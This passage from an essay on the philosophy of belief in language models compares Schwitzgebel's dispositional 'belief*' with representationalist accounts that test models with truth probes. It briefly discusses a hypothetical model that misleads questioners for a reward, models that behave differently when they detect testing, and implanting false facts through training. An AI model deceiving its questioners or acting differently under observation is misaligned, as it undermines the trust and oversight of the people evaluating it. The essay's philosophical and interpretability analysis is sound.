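Schwitzgebel therefore introduces a second concept, belief*, for use while the question of consciousness remains open. A system has a belief*, whether or not it has any experiences, if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of networks of behavioural ones. A robot could be a perfect example of a believer* and still be only an in-between believer. He predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and that the word "belief" will then have changed its meaning.

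We already make allowances of this kind for animals. A dog that believes there is a bone by the tree has none of the verbal dispositions of a human who believes it. Schwitzgebel suggests that we agree to ignore that part of the stereotype, and since everyone knows dogs can't talk, nobody is misled. With language models we would be ignoring the experiences, and people disagree about whether models have any. Someone who hears that a model "believes" something could easily be misled, so the asterisk is useful.

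*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a less demanding use of the word "belief". It argues that our everyday practice of describing language models as knowing, believing and wanting things gives us some reason to accept those descriptions, though further evidence could override that reason. The argument covers only descriptions that don't carry heavy metaphysical commitments, and the paper is more cautious about claims that a model is conscious. A supporter of this view and Schwitzgebel could agree about everything a model does, and about how little we know of its experiences, but disagree about whether "belief" is the right word.

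A model can thus be an in-between believer for either of two unrelated reasons. It may lack experience, or its dispositions may divide over p. A lack of experience would affect all of a model's beliefs equally, including those on which its answers, its reasoning and every probe agree. A truth probe could not show whether a model lacks experience, and changing its answers could not make up for the lack. Divided dispositions concern a particular claim, so the same model might be divided over whether a museum is open on Mondays but not at all over the capital of France.

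To interpret a conflict between a probe reading and a model's answer, we need to ask whether the model believes* p, believes* not-p, or is somewhere in between. Only divided dispositions matter for this question, and we can try to answer it without knowing whether the model is conscious.

### The five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel proposes that a language model might believe* p if it meets five conditions:

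1. When someone asks it directly about p, it would consistently output p or text of similar content.
2. It would frequently output p, or text of similar content, when p is relevant to something else it is writing. For example, p might support a further claim q, and someone might have asked about q.
3. It would rarely output the negation of p, or text that would count as a claim of ignorance about p if a human had written it. The same goes for the negation of anything that follows straightforwardly from p and its other beliefs*.
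4. When p and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply q, and the truth of q matters to the text it is about to produce, it will usually either output q or go into a state that makes q a likelier output later on.
5. These dispositions are relatively stable unless the model receives new evidence against p.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves words such as "consistently" and "commonly" vague, as we do when we describe someone's personality. He also allows for further conditions, since robots, for example, can show what they believe* by how they move. Suppose a nursing robot normally goes straight to the second drawer for a patient's pills, and someone moves the pills while the robot is away. If the robot goes to the second drawer when the pills are next due and asks whether somebody has moved them, it is natural to say it believed* they were still there.

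A single stated answer bears mainly on the first condition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which cites the idea of belief*, also tested whether a model's answers fit together. If a model said that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, the test checked whether it also said that blackbirds have wings. This is a better test than one question, but a model may have learned separately that blackbirds have wings, in which case its third answer doesn't show that it drew the inference. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question answering is a "narrow window" onto a model's beliefs.

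Schwitzgebel's judgment of current models is mixed. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron. It then reasoned that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element must have number 27, "which is iron". Next it listed manganese, iron and cobalt as numbers 25, 26 and 27, and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other attempts it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. ChatGPT 4.5 was similarly inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel thinks it is probably not right to say that these models had beliefs* on such matters.

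According to Schwitzgebel, language models are very stable about widely known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, and make good use of them in their inferences. He thinks this is probably enough for belief*, given that human believers are not perfectly consistent either. It is harder to say where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins. He recommends asking only whether an ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. His examples of failure come from particular models in early 2025, and he notes that the situation is changing fast, so the examples are not good evidence about newer models.

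The problem with manganese was visible in the text, so no probe was needed to find it. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning is also output. If it reasons that the element is cobalt and then answers iron, two of its behavioural dispositions conflict, and a probe reading would not change the verdict.

### Whether an internal state can be part of the profile

Researchers can record every activation of a model they run on their own computers, which nobody can do with a human brain. If superficial facts are those that people can readily observe, activations may seem to count as superficial.

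Schwitzgebel can answer that the surface, as he describes it in his 2012 paper, consists of features that people would recognise as typical of having the attitude, whether or not they are easy to measure. Nobody would recognise a list of 4,096 numbers as typical of thinking that a museum is closed, at least not without a probe and a set of labelled sentences. We also care about a friend's opinion of dungarees because of what she will say, feel and do. But this answer depends on what people care about. If we came to rely on probe readings in our everyday dealings with models, his pragmatic approach would give him some reason to move the boundary.

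The fourth condition for belief* raises a more serious objection. A model can satisfy it without outputting q, by entering "a state that facilitates the future output of Q". Such a state is internal. If a model's profile includes some internal states, a probe might detect one of them, so it seems a probe reading could reveal part of the profile after all.

How far this objection succeeds depends on how Schwitzgebel defines cognitive dispositions. He defines them as dispositions to enter states that we can define in terms of other behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. He thinks we could in principle avoid circularity by eliminating all the cognitive terms at once, using a technique he takes from David Lewis. We would write down everything we know about how beliefs, intentions and similar states lead to one another, to experiences and to behaviour. We would then replace each cognitive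 term with a phrase like "some state that plays this role", so that each cognitive state is identified entirely by its connections. For belief*, we would leave the experiences out.

A pattern of activations can be part of a model's dispositional profile. Suppose a traveller tells a model that she arrives on Monday morning and would like to see a museum, and the model enters a state that makes it likely to suggest a Monday visit several sentences later. This state counts towards the belief* that the museum is open on Mondays. If the same model says the museum is closed on Mondays when asked directly, its profile is to some extent divided, and a probe that detected the state would have detected part of that division.

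However, the state counts because of what it leads to. To know that the probe has found such a state, researchers would have to show that it makes the Monday suggestion more likely, for example by altering the activations and checking whether the itinerary changes. The probe's ability to sort true sentences from false ones with 98 per cent accuracy would not show this. The objection therefore shows that a probe can detect part of the profile, but not that a conflict between probe and answer is enough for a divided profile, because we still need evidence about what the detected state does.

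The small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems is a harder case. Its internal scores leaned less towards YES when a conclusion was invalid, but never enough to change the answer. It had a state that facilitated the output NO only in the weak sense that NO was less unlikely than it would otherwise have been. But Schwitzgebel treats dispositions as generalisations about what would happen across a range of relevant, normal conditions, and the model never answered NO under the conditions tested, only after researchers moved the cut-off.

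The small model arguably had the capacity to separate valid from invalid conclusions, but no tendency to do so in its answers. If knowledge is a capacity and belief a tendency, as Schwitzgebel suggests, this may explain why people want to say such a model "knows better" even when there is little reason to say it believes its answer is false. Its answers are also a poor guide to its beliefs*. The invalid conclusions usually differed from valid ones by a flipped negation, so the model often accepted both a conclusion and its opposite, which violates the third condition.

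### Three models with the same conflict

An example with invented figures shows how much a conflict between answers and probe readings leaves open. Three language models that work as travel assistants match in their answers and probe scores on p, the claim that a certain museum is closed on Mondays. In the test setting, each model affirms p in answer to 96 per cent of direct questions, but a probe gives p a score of 0.1, which indicates not-p.

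Researchers then test whether a model reasons from p by asking questions that depend on p without mentioning it. For example, they might ask on how many days a visitor staying from Friday to Monday could go to the museum. The answer is three if the museum closes on Mondays and four if it doesn't. To test whether the model chooses as if p were true, they let it book tickets and record whether it avoids Mondays. They also repeat the direct questions in settings where nothing depends on the answer.

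| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms p in the test setting | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Probe score for p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reasons from p | 94% | 35% | Hardly ever |
| Chooses as if p | 95% | 30% | Hardly ever |
| Affirms p without a reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Believes* p | In between | Believes* not-p |

Model X believes* that the museum is closed on Mondays. It gives that answer, works out visitors' options accordingly and books other days. It lapses occasionally, as people do. The probe may have picked up something other than what the model treats as true. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe fitted to true and false sentences might be tracking a related property, such as whether experts widely believe the claim.

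Friedman and Duede would raise another doubt about X. People sometimes accept a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. A cautious traveller might plan as if the museum were closed on Mondays to avoid a wasted trip, although she has no opinion on whether it is. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays fairly constant across contexts. A truth probe is too coarse to separate the two. Friedman and Duede instead recommend varying the context, for example by changing the model's instructions, the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. If X stops avoiding Mondays as soon as mistakes matter less, it probably only accepts p.

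The low probe score could still be useful to someone investigating X. No test covers every situation, and a model might behave differently when it can detect that someone is testing it. If most models with similar scores had turned out to act as if not-p in some setting, researchers would have good reason to keep looking for a situation in which X says, infers or does something that fits not-p. If there is no such situation, the probe score does not make X any less of a believer in p.

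### Model Y and divided dispositions

Model Y says that the museum is closed on Mondays but usually books visitors in on a Monday. Suppose that in nearly all the cases where it does not reason from the claim that the museum is closed on Mondays, or choose as if that were true, it plans as though the museum were open. It gets no reward for saying that the museum is closed, and it says so just as often when nothing is at stake.

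Y is an in-between case. It satisfies the first condition for believing* p but falls well short of the condition that it use p in its other outputs. It fits believing* not-p even less well, since it denies not-p almost every time someone asks. It also doesn't plainly lack a belief* either way, because an assistant with no belief* about the museum's hours would tend to say that it didn't know, or suggest checking the website.

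Low confidence would also look different. Schwitzgebel says that people who are less sure of something hesitate, qualify their assertions, and may refuse to commit when the penalty for error is high. An unsure host would check the fridge before offering a guest a beer. But Y gives an unqualified answer 96 per cent of the time.

Y may resemble Schwitzgebel, who could recall a half-forgotten telephone number only with a prompt. The researchers can check this by asking Y whether the museum opens on Mondays just before they ask it to book tickets. If Y now avoids Mondays, it mainly fails to retrieve p when nothing prompts it. If Y says that the museum is closed and then books a Monday visit, the division remains even after a prompt. Either result would be more useful to the travel company than a yes or no answer about whether Y believes* p.

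There is no exact percentage at which Y would become a believer*. If Y reasoned from p and chose as if p in 70 per cent of cases, whether we would be justified in saying that it believed* p would depend on our purposes. Someone who only wanted Y to answer questions about opening hours could already say that it believes* the museum is closed on Mondays, but someone who wanted it to book tickets would be unwise to say so.

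### Model Z and excusing conditions

In the test setting, the prompt offers Model Z points for saying that the museum is closed on Mondays. Everywhere else, Z says that the museum is open on Mondays, counts Monday among a visitor's options and books Monday tickets. Z believes* not-p. Its test answers depart from the profile of a believer* in not-p, but the reward excuses them, just as Joe's stinginess excuses his denial that he has any beer.

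The excuse works only if there is independent evidence of a motive. On a dispositional account, a motive is itself a pattern in what the subject does. If Z also changed its answers on other topics when offered points, and changed them back when the points were withdrawn, we would have good grounds for saying it gives these answers for the reward. If all we knew was that Z says "closed" in one setting and "open" in others, attributing the difference to a motive would add nothing, because we could excuse any inconsistency this way.

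The prompt might instead change what Z believes* for the length of the conversation. Z might, for instance, treat the offer of points as evidence that "closed" is the correct answer. The researchers can check what Z books during the rewarded conversations. If it avoided Mondays there, that would suggest its belief* had shifted. If it says that the museum is closed but still books Monday tickets, the lapse is confined to the answer that earns the points, as we would expect if Z were misleading its questioner.

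Other human excuses probably have counterparts in models. Schwitzgebel mentions someone preparing to play a character who likes plaid dungarees, and a prompt may ask a model to play a character who holds false opinions. Schwitzgebel also excuses people who do not understand the language of a question or are physically unable to reply. A model may handle a language badly, or a filter may block its reply before the user sees it. None of these circumstances need count against a belief* that is clear everywhere else.

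A strong bias towards one reply, like the small logic model's habit of answering YES, is a less convincing excuse. Schwitzgebel says that distraction and faulty reasoning only partly excuse a person, and such a bias seems closer to them than to being held at gunpoint. It also matters how much of the model's conduct we would have to excuse. If a model does little except answer questions, and we excuse its answers whenever a probe disagrees, then knowing what it believes* will hardly help users predict its answers.

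Under a dispositional account, Z is a candidate for lying because it asserts something it believes* to be false and has a motive for doing so. Whether Z is lying depends on whether belief* is enough for lying and on what else lying requires. Model Y gives the same answer just as often, but it has no determinate belief* that the answer could contradict.

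## The rival view that the internal representation is the belief

Model Y says that the museum is closed on Mondays but then books visitors in on a Monday. A representationalist would want to know what inside Y causes it to do both before agreeing that Y has no determinate belief about the museum. Y may have stored the fact that the museum is closed on Mondays but fail to retrieve it when making bookings. Or it may have stored two incompatible claims, one of which guides its answers and the other its bookings. A dispositionalist would regard these as two possible explanations of the same in-between state, while a representationalist would regard them as different accounts of what Y believes.

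### Storage and access

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum give a detailed representationalist reply to Schwitzgebel's examples of divided people. They think the metaphor of the "belief box" has misled his side of the debate. The metaphor was meant to explain how someone can believe, doubt or hope the same thing, because one representation can play different roles in her mind. It was not a theory of memory, and it doesn't imply that all of a person's beliefs are stored in one place.

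Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis, for instance, once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. On this view, Juliet has an egalitarian belief, which she draws on when she speaks and makes plans, and a racist belief in another fragment, which affects her less deliberate behaviour. Geraldine also believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even while she is working on a client's account and thinking about neither.

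Representationalists explain fading memories differently. Someone who can no longer recall Konstantin's surname may have lost the representation of it, or may still have it and be unable to reach it. If he can pick the name out of a list, he still has the representation. Access can vary in how many mental systems can use a representation, how much effort they need to do so, and how strongly it affects behaviour. So a representationalist can accept everything Schwitzgebel says about how the name gradually fades and add a hypothesis about what has gone wrong.

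Moore and Botterill argue that in-between cases differ in kind, and that describing them all as partial matches to a stereotype hides the differences. They classify Konstantin's name as a problem of access and Antonio's religious wavering as a conflict between beliefs. They suggest that Ben and Juliet belong to a third group, in which a conscious belief competes with a state that only some subsystem can use. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can identify shapes there and walk around obstacles.

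The comparison fits the version of Juliet that Moore and Botterill discuss, who says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to pictures of conventional white beauty. It fits the professor in Schwitzgebel's 2010 paper less well, because she consciously judges that a particular applicant is not very capable and uses that judgment to decide whom to hire. A fragment with these effects is not confined to a subsystem. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that Juliet draws on different fragments in different situations, but they would then need evidence for the fragments besides the inconsistent behaviour that the fragments are supposed to explain.

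Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think an experiment could help answer this, because inferring a claim usually takes longer than retrieving one. If people are slower to agree that there are fewer than 127 planets, they have probably inferred it on the spot. Timing would not help in the same way with a language model, since it runs every token through the same number of layers. Researchers would have to examine or alter its activations.

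### What dispositions leave unexplained

Representationalists also argue that dispositionalism describes patterns without explaining them. One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did a deliberately boring task, turning knobs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell people waiting to take part that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

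According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict, and they reduce it in whatever way is easiest. Someone who lied for $20 had a good reason, but someone who lied for $1 had almost none, and lying without a good reason conflicted with her belief that she was a decent person. She could remove the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the same theory to explain why Geraldine is so hard on her friend at lunch. The subject of teenagers and drugs activates both of her beliefs about her son, and she relieves the discomfort by condemning someone else.

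Another example is a card-sorting task. People who have to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups should end up with the same pile. A representationalist can say that the second group's belief about the task contains two negations, which take extra work to apply to each card. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to be slower, but this only restates the result.

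Schwitzgebel can accept that representations cause these patterns while denying that believing consists in having a certain kind of representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should identify belief with whatever explains the patterns, and that if representations explain them, the dispositionalist has given up the argument. But this doesn't always follow. Brain chemistry may explain why someone is hot-tempered, and we can still say that being hot-tempered is a matter of getting angry easily. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that personality traits can help predict conduct without being part of the mechanism that produces it, so they need to show that belief differs from traits in this respect.

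Representationalists' best reason for identifying beliefs with internal representations comes from the inferences people draw. Believing that tigers are striped and that the animal in the cage is a tiger can cause someone to believe that it is striped. The two beliefs seem to combine because they share a part, the concept of a tiger, and it is hard to see how dispositions could share parts. Schwitzgebel can still treat the new belief as a further disposition and leave psychology to explain how it arose. He can accept that the inference works by combining representations, but he has to treat those representations as something other than the beliefs themselves.

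### Beliefs with no typical pattern of behaviour

Moore and Botterill reject the dispositional stereotype because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what else she believes and wants. Most people won't drink from a cup they think contains hemlock, but Socrates was certain his cup contained it and drank anyway.

Schwitzgebel would answer that Socrates had unusual reasons and that a stereotype holds only if other things are equal. Moore and Botterill think this works only for a few convenient examples, such as the belief that it is raining, because most people want to stay dry. The effects of believing that it is 6.30 in the morning vary enormously, so one person may go back to sleep while another rushes to catch a train. And a belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has almost no regular connection with what ordinary people want. At most, someone who believes it will tend to say so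 if she wants to be informative. On their view, a belief is stored information, and its effects depend on the rest of the person's mind.

They compare dispositionalism to defining the distance between two places by how long it takes to travel between them by various means of transport. The journey times depend on the distance, but they are not the distance itself.

The objection does not refute Schwitzgebel outright, because he can include a person's desires in the conditions of a disposition. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there *if she wants a beer*. But it does show why it can be hard to infer a belief from behaviour without knowing what the subject is trying to do. As in the Napoleon example, the main sign of most beliefs a language model might have is what the model says, and that sign is ambiguous if we don't know whether the model is trying to inform us.

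### Looking for belief inside a model

The psychological laws that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe come from research on humans. If a state had to obey all of them to be a belief, including the laws about discomfort, a language model might lack beliefs for reasons unrelated to how it handles information. A representationalist who wants to leave open whether language models have beliefs needs to describe the role of belief in a way that a model could satisfy.

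Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose such a description. They start from the difficulty of measuring a model's beliefs by the methods that economists and decision theorists use on people. One method is to ask a person for her degree of belief $x$ in a claim, and pay her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is $q$, the payment she expects is

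$$q\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-x^2],$$

which is highest when $x = q$. For example, someone whose real degree of belief is 0.75 expects about 81 cents if she reports it honestly and 75 cents if she claims to be certain. The method gives her a reason to be honest, provided that she wants money. A model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change everything inside a model and restart it in exactly the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They don't claim that every believer must have one. They recommend the approach for language models because there is so much internal evidence and, in their view, so little behaviour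 to go on. The second reason is weaker for models that carry out tasks, such as the travel assistants, because both their answers and their bookings are evidence.

A representation counts as belief-like, on this proposal, to the extent that it meets four standards.

### Accuracy and coherence

**Accuracy** requires that the content researchers decode from the representation be mostly true on subjects where they would expect the model to have true beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. If a model answered geography questions correctly but a probe classified the same facts no better than chance, the probe would have failed to find whatever the model was relying on.

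The standard does not require accuracy about everything, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe many falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, but reasonableness is much harder to check than truth. Researchers therefore have to test accuracy on settled facts and cannot use claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although they might well want to know whether the model believes them.

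*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) shows why this restriction matters. Probes trained to predict whether answers were correct could not separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones as it generated them. The probes were much better at predicting retraction, since the model tended to take back answers the probes classified as wrong and stand by those they classified as right. Someone who required accuracy in every case would dismiss these results, even though we would expect a person who sincerely believed a false answer to stand by it.

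A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that it detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on a list of settled facts. The true sentences may also be the ones that most Westerners accept, or that are easy to verify online. A probe could detect either property instead and still classify nearly every sentence correctly.

**Coherence** requires that the representation treat logically related sentences consistently, and that it cover combinations of sentences as well as simple ones. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. If it believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. For degrees of belief, the scores should roughly obey the laws of probability, so that for example

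$$P(p) + P(\text{not-}p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(p \text{ and } q) \leq P(p).$$

In the Sting example, the probe gave "Sting is a police officer" a score of 0.08, so it should give "Sting is not a police officer" about 0.92. If it gave 0.10 instead, it would be classifying both sentences as false, and the 0.08 score would be poor evidence that the model believed Sting was not a police officer.

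Herrmann and Levinstein found failures like this in earlier work, when they tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which had been highly accurate on sentences without negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once they added negated sentences, even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

Like accuracy, coherence alone is too weak to identify belief. A model could coherently represent which sentences are true in some imaginary world without believing them. Researchers can, however, test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

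### Uniformity and use

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across different subjects. A truth direction that researchers find with sentences about cities should also separate true from false sentences about plants and numbers. If researchers had to reverse the direction for numbers, that would count as a different method, and the requirement would not be met. Uniformity would allow researchers to read a model's opinion on questions whose answers they do not know.

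The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that Marks and Tegmark sometimes found different truth directions even for ordinary and negated statements about cities. However, *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that, across three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), truth probes seemed to generalise better in the larger models.

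A representationalist has no obvious reason to require uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a practical requirement that makes a representation useful to people studying the model. They allow that a model might track truth piecemeal and have beliefs in some sense, without having one representation that serves for all of them. They also expect better tools to reveal uniform patterns that simple probes miss, but a new tool wouldn't give the model beliefs it had lacked. So a lack of uniformity is mainly a reason to distrust a probe on new subjects, and only weak evidence that the model believes nothing about them.

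**Use** requires that the model tend to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to output. Researchers test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If they push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, they have some evidence that the representation was guiding its advice. If the probe's score changes but the advice stays the same, the probe has probably found information that the model computes but doesn't rely on.

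*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* reports an intervention of this kind. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it treat its answer as correct, it became less likely to retract the answer. This is better evidence that the model uses the representation than the probe's success at predicting retractions, because a probe can predict behaviour by detecting something that only accompanies the behaviour's cause.

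A change in output does not always show that the model uses a representation, because pushing activations far from their usual values may simply disrupt the model. Researchers need to compare the result with that of a push of the same size in an unrelated direction. They also need to know what output to expect. This is easy with grammar, since changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model more likely to continue with "is" than "are". It is harder with belief, because models that aim to inform us and models that aim to deceive us both do better if their beliefs are true, but say different things. A use test therefore works best on tasks where the model's aim is clear, like recommending the cheaper of two record players to someone who wants to save money.

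### Testing all four standards together

The work described so far tests one or two standards at a time. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four using controlled linear probes. They applied the probes to the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and to the outputs of individual attention heads, which are small components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

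Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models met the standard of accuracy well. The models also met the standard of use, since pushing activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed their behavior. When the probes were trained on varied data, the truth directions were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate across the models. To measure it, Mendozza and Søgaard used calibrated probes, whose scores can be read as probabilities, and applied probes to datasets they had not been trained on. The results were particularly encouraging for individual attention heads. They conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief, according to some standard philosophical accounts.

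The result for use matters most for representationalism, because a representation that the model doesn't use would not be a belief, however accurate it was. The uniformity result is a little less impressive than it sounds. Training on varied data pushes a probe to find a direction that works for all of it, so the probe should be tested on a subject unlike any in the training set. "Moderate" coherence leaves the central question unsettled, because people are not fully coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a model be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

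### What the view implies for a conflict

According to representationalism, when a model's answer conflicts with a probe, the model believes what the probe reads if the representation the probe detects guides its behaviour in the way a belief would. In that case, the answer fails to express the model's belief. If the representation does not guide the model's behaviour, the reading does not show a belief. Schwitzgebel's Andi has a sentence about giraffes stored in her head, but it plays no part in guiding her behaviour. A representationalist who requires beliefs to play that part can agree with Schwitzgebel that she does not believe the sentence.

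Suppose researchers apply the rule to the three travel assistants. Each answers that the museum is closed on Mondays, but its probe score of 0.1 indicates that the museum is open. The researchers adjust the activations until the score rises to 0.9, then observe how the models behave.

After the push, Model X behaves just as before. The representation the probe read did not affect X's behavior, and X presumably has some other representation of the museum's hours that the probe missed. Model Z used to book Monday tickets, but now it avoids Mondays and no longer counts Monday among a visitor's options. So Z believed before the push that the museum was open on Mondays. These verdicts match the dispositional ones so far, but they rest on different evidence.

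Model Y begins to avoid Mondays in 90 per cent of its bookings instead of 30 per cent, while its direct answers don't change. The representation therefore guides Y's bookings but has no influence on its answers. Under the rule, Y believes the museum is open only if this is enough guidance, but the rule doesn't specify how much is enough. A representationalist might look for a second representation behind Y's answers and conclude that Y believes both things. But if the first representation guided only a tenth of Y's bookings, it would be odd to insist that it was a belief in the fullest sense.

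### Borderline beliefs for representationalists

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation can meet their standards to different degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. This brings back borderline cases, since a representation may be accurate and fairly coherent but only slightly influence the output, and there need be no exact point at which its influence becomes large enough for belief.

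A model's belief can be borderline in two ways. If the model's whole system for representing truth is only moderately coherent, then everything it "believes" is only moderately belief-like, including that Paris is in France. But this doesn't explain why a model would be in between about the museum's hours in particular. For that, a representationalist needs the degrees of access that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. The representation of the museum's hours might reach the part of the model that makes bookings but not the part that answers questions, while the representation of Paris reaches both.

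The representationalists Moore and Botterill accept that having a representation that p does not settle what a person really believes, and that this can be vague even when we know exactly which representations she has and what they do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect everyday yes-or-no descriptions of belief to break down often, but they blame the descriptions. They think psychology can discover facts about belief that everyday talk misses, and they are willing to assume, at least for the sake of argument, that there is always a definite fact about whether a person believes what she represents.

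Their position is easier to maintain if the role of belief has precise boundaries, and the evidence from models suggests that it doesn't. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared false facts implanted by further training on synthetic documents with false facts supplied in a prompt. It asked the models to criticise text containing the false fact, and had them debate another model that argued against it. The trained models held on to the fact, while the prompted ones gave it up to a substantial extent. The trained models also kept the fact when they reasoned for longer before answering. A model can rely on a prompted claim in many of its answers and still give it up when challenged, so whether the claim counts as a belief depends on how much stability we require. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time.

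These are tests of behaviour, so a dispositionalist can use them too. But when a claim is unstable, a representationalist can also ask, for example, whether the challenge erased the representation or only stopped the model from using it. If the model acts on the claim again as soon as the debate ends, the second explanation is more likely.

### Why the representational view still needs behaviour

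Friedman and Duede's argument that interpretability needs behaviour has some force here, because what a difference in activations means to a model depends on what the model does with it. One of the four standards, use, refers to behaviour directly. Even accuracy depends on behaviour indirectly, because researchers have to choose facts that they expect the model to know, and they expect this in large part because the model has performed successfully.

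The best reply is to accept that behaviour is indispensable evidence of belief but deny that belief consists in behaviour. In Moore and Botterill's comparison, we can discover a distance by timing a journey, but the distance is not a length of time. Once researchers have checked a probe against behaviour in many clear cases, they can use it where behaviour is weak evidence, such as when a model has a motive to mislead them. Researchers who relied only on behaviour would struggle there, because the model might keep up the pretence in every setting they thought to test.

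This reply protects the claim that beliefs are representations, but researchers still need to keep checking their probes. The cases where a probe would be most useful are often unlike the ones on which they validated it. If a probe tracks expert opinion instead of truth, the error won't show until someone asks about a subject on which the model disagrees with the experts. Researchers who apply a probe to a new subject, or to a model under pressure to deceive, therefore need an independent test of whether the model uses the representation in that setting too.

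### How widely available a belief must be

The small logic model had information about which conclusions were valid, and this information affected the scores of its two possible replies but never changed an answer. The model used the representation only in a very weak sense. If any influence on any part of the system were enough for belief, the model would believe that hundreds of the conclusions it accepted were invalid. Most people would also have a great many beliefs that they could never state or reason from, such as whatever the early visual system registers about edges.

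Many philosophers therefore require beliefs to be integrated to some degree, so that they are available for many purposes and can combine with other beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call belief "inferentially promiscuous", meaning it can serve as a premise in reasoning about almost anything. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays can use this to plan a trip, correct a friend or work out when the guards have a day off. A state that can only produce the sentence "the museum is closed on Mondays" is more like a reflex than a belief.

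Their theory of fragments is in tension with the idea that beliefs combine freely, because a belief in one fragment is not available everywhere. They can reconcile the two by saying that a belief combines freely with others in its own fragment, but then the size of the fragment matters. If Juliet's racist belief informs her grading, hiring and conversation, it can combine with many other beliefs. But if a model's fragment contains one fact and affects one kind of reply, calling the representation of that fact a belief seems to add little.

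Blindsight raises the same difficulty in people. A patient may walk around a chair she says she cannot see. A representation of the chair guides her steps, but she won't mention the chair or warn anyone about it. We could say that she believes the chair is there, that only her visual system registers it, or that she is in between. The details of her case matter more than the label. If she began to avoid the chair when planning a route, we would have more reason to say she believes it is there.

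Researchers can test integration in a model by extending the test of use: they alter one representation and check whether direct answers, inferences, choices and retractions all change together. The retraction experiments did part of this test. They showed that the state the probes detected influenced whether a model took back its answer, but not that the model could use the same state to solve a related problem or warn another user. Evidence of these further effects would strengthen the case that the state was a belief.

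The more integration a representationalist demands, the closer the view comes to dispositionalism in practice, because a representation that shapes a model's answers, inferences and choices will give the model most of the dispositions of a believer*. The two views would still disagree about a model that had all these dispositions without any single representation behind them. A travel assistant might, for example, have separately memorised the right reply to every question about the museum and the right booking for every day of the week. If the pattern is broad and stable enough, Schwitzgebel would say that the assistant believes* the museum is closed on Mondays. A representationalist would say that it only behaves as if it did, because no stored information about Mondays connects its replies.

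## Other verdicts: the model believes its answer, shifts, holds both beliefs, is unsure or believes nothing

Model Y nearly always answers that the museum is closed on Mondays, but it usually reasons and makes bookings as if it were open. A dispositionalist puts Y in between believing and not believing that the museum is closed. When Schwitzgebel proposed this verdict for divided people, he remarked that none of the philosophers who had recently written about them shared it. He suspects that most of them wanted a simple answer: yes, no or a number. His suspicion doesn't refute their views, and one or two of them fit some language models better than they fit people.

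### Belief as considered judgment

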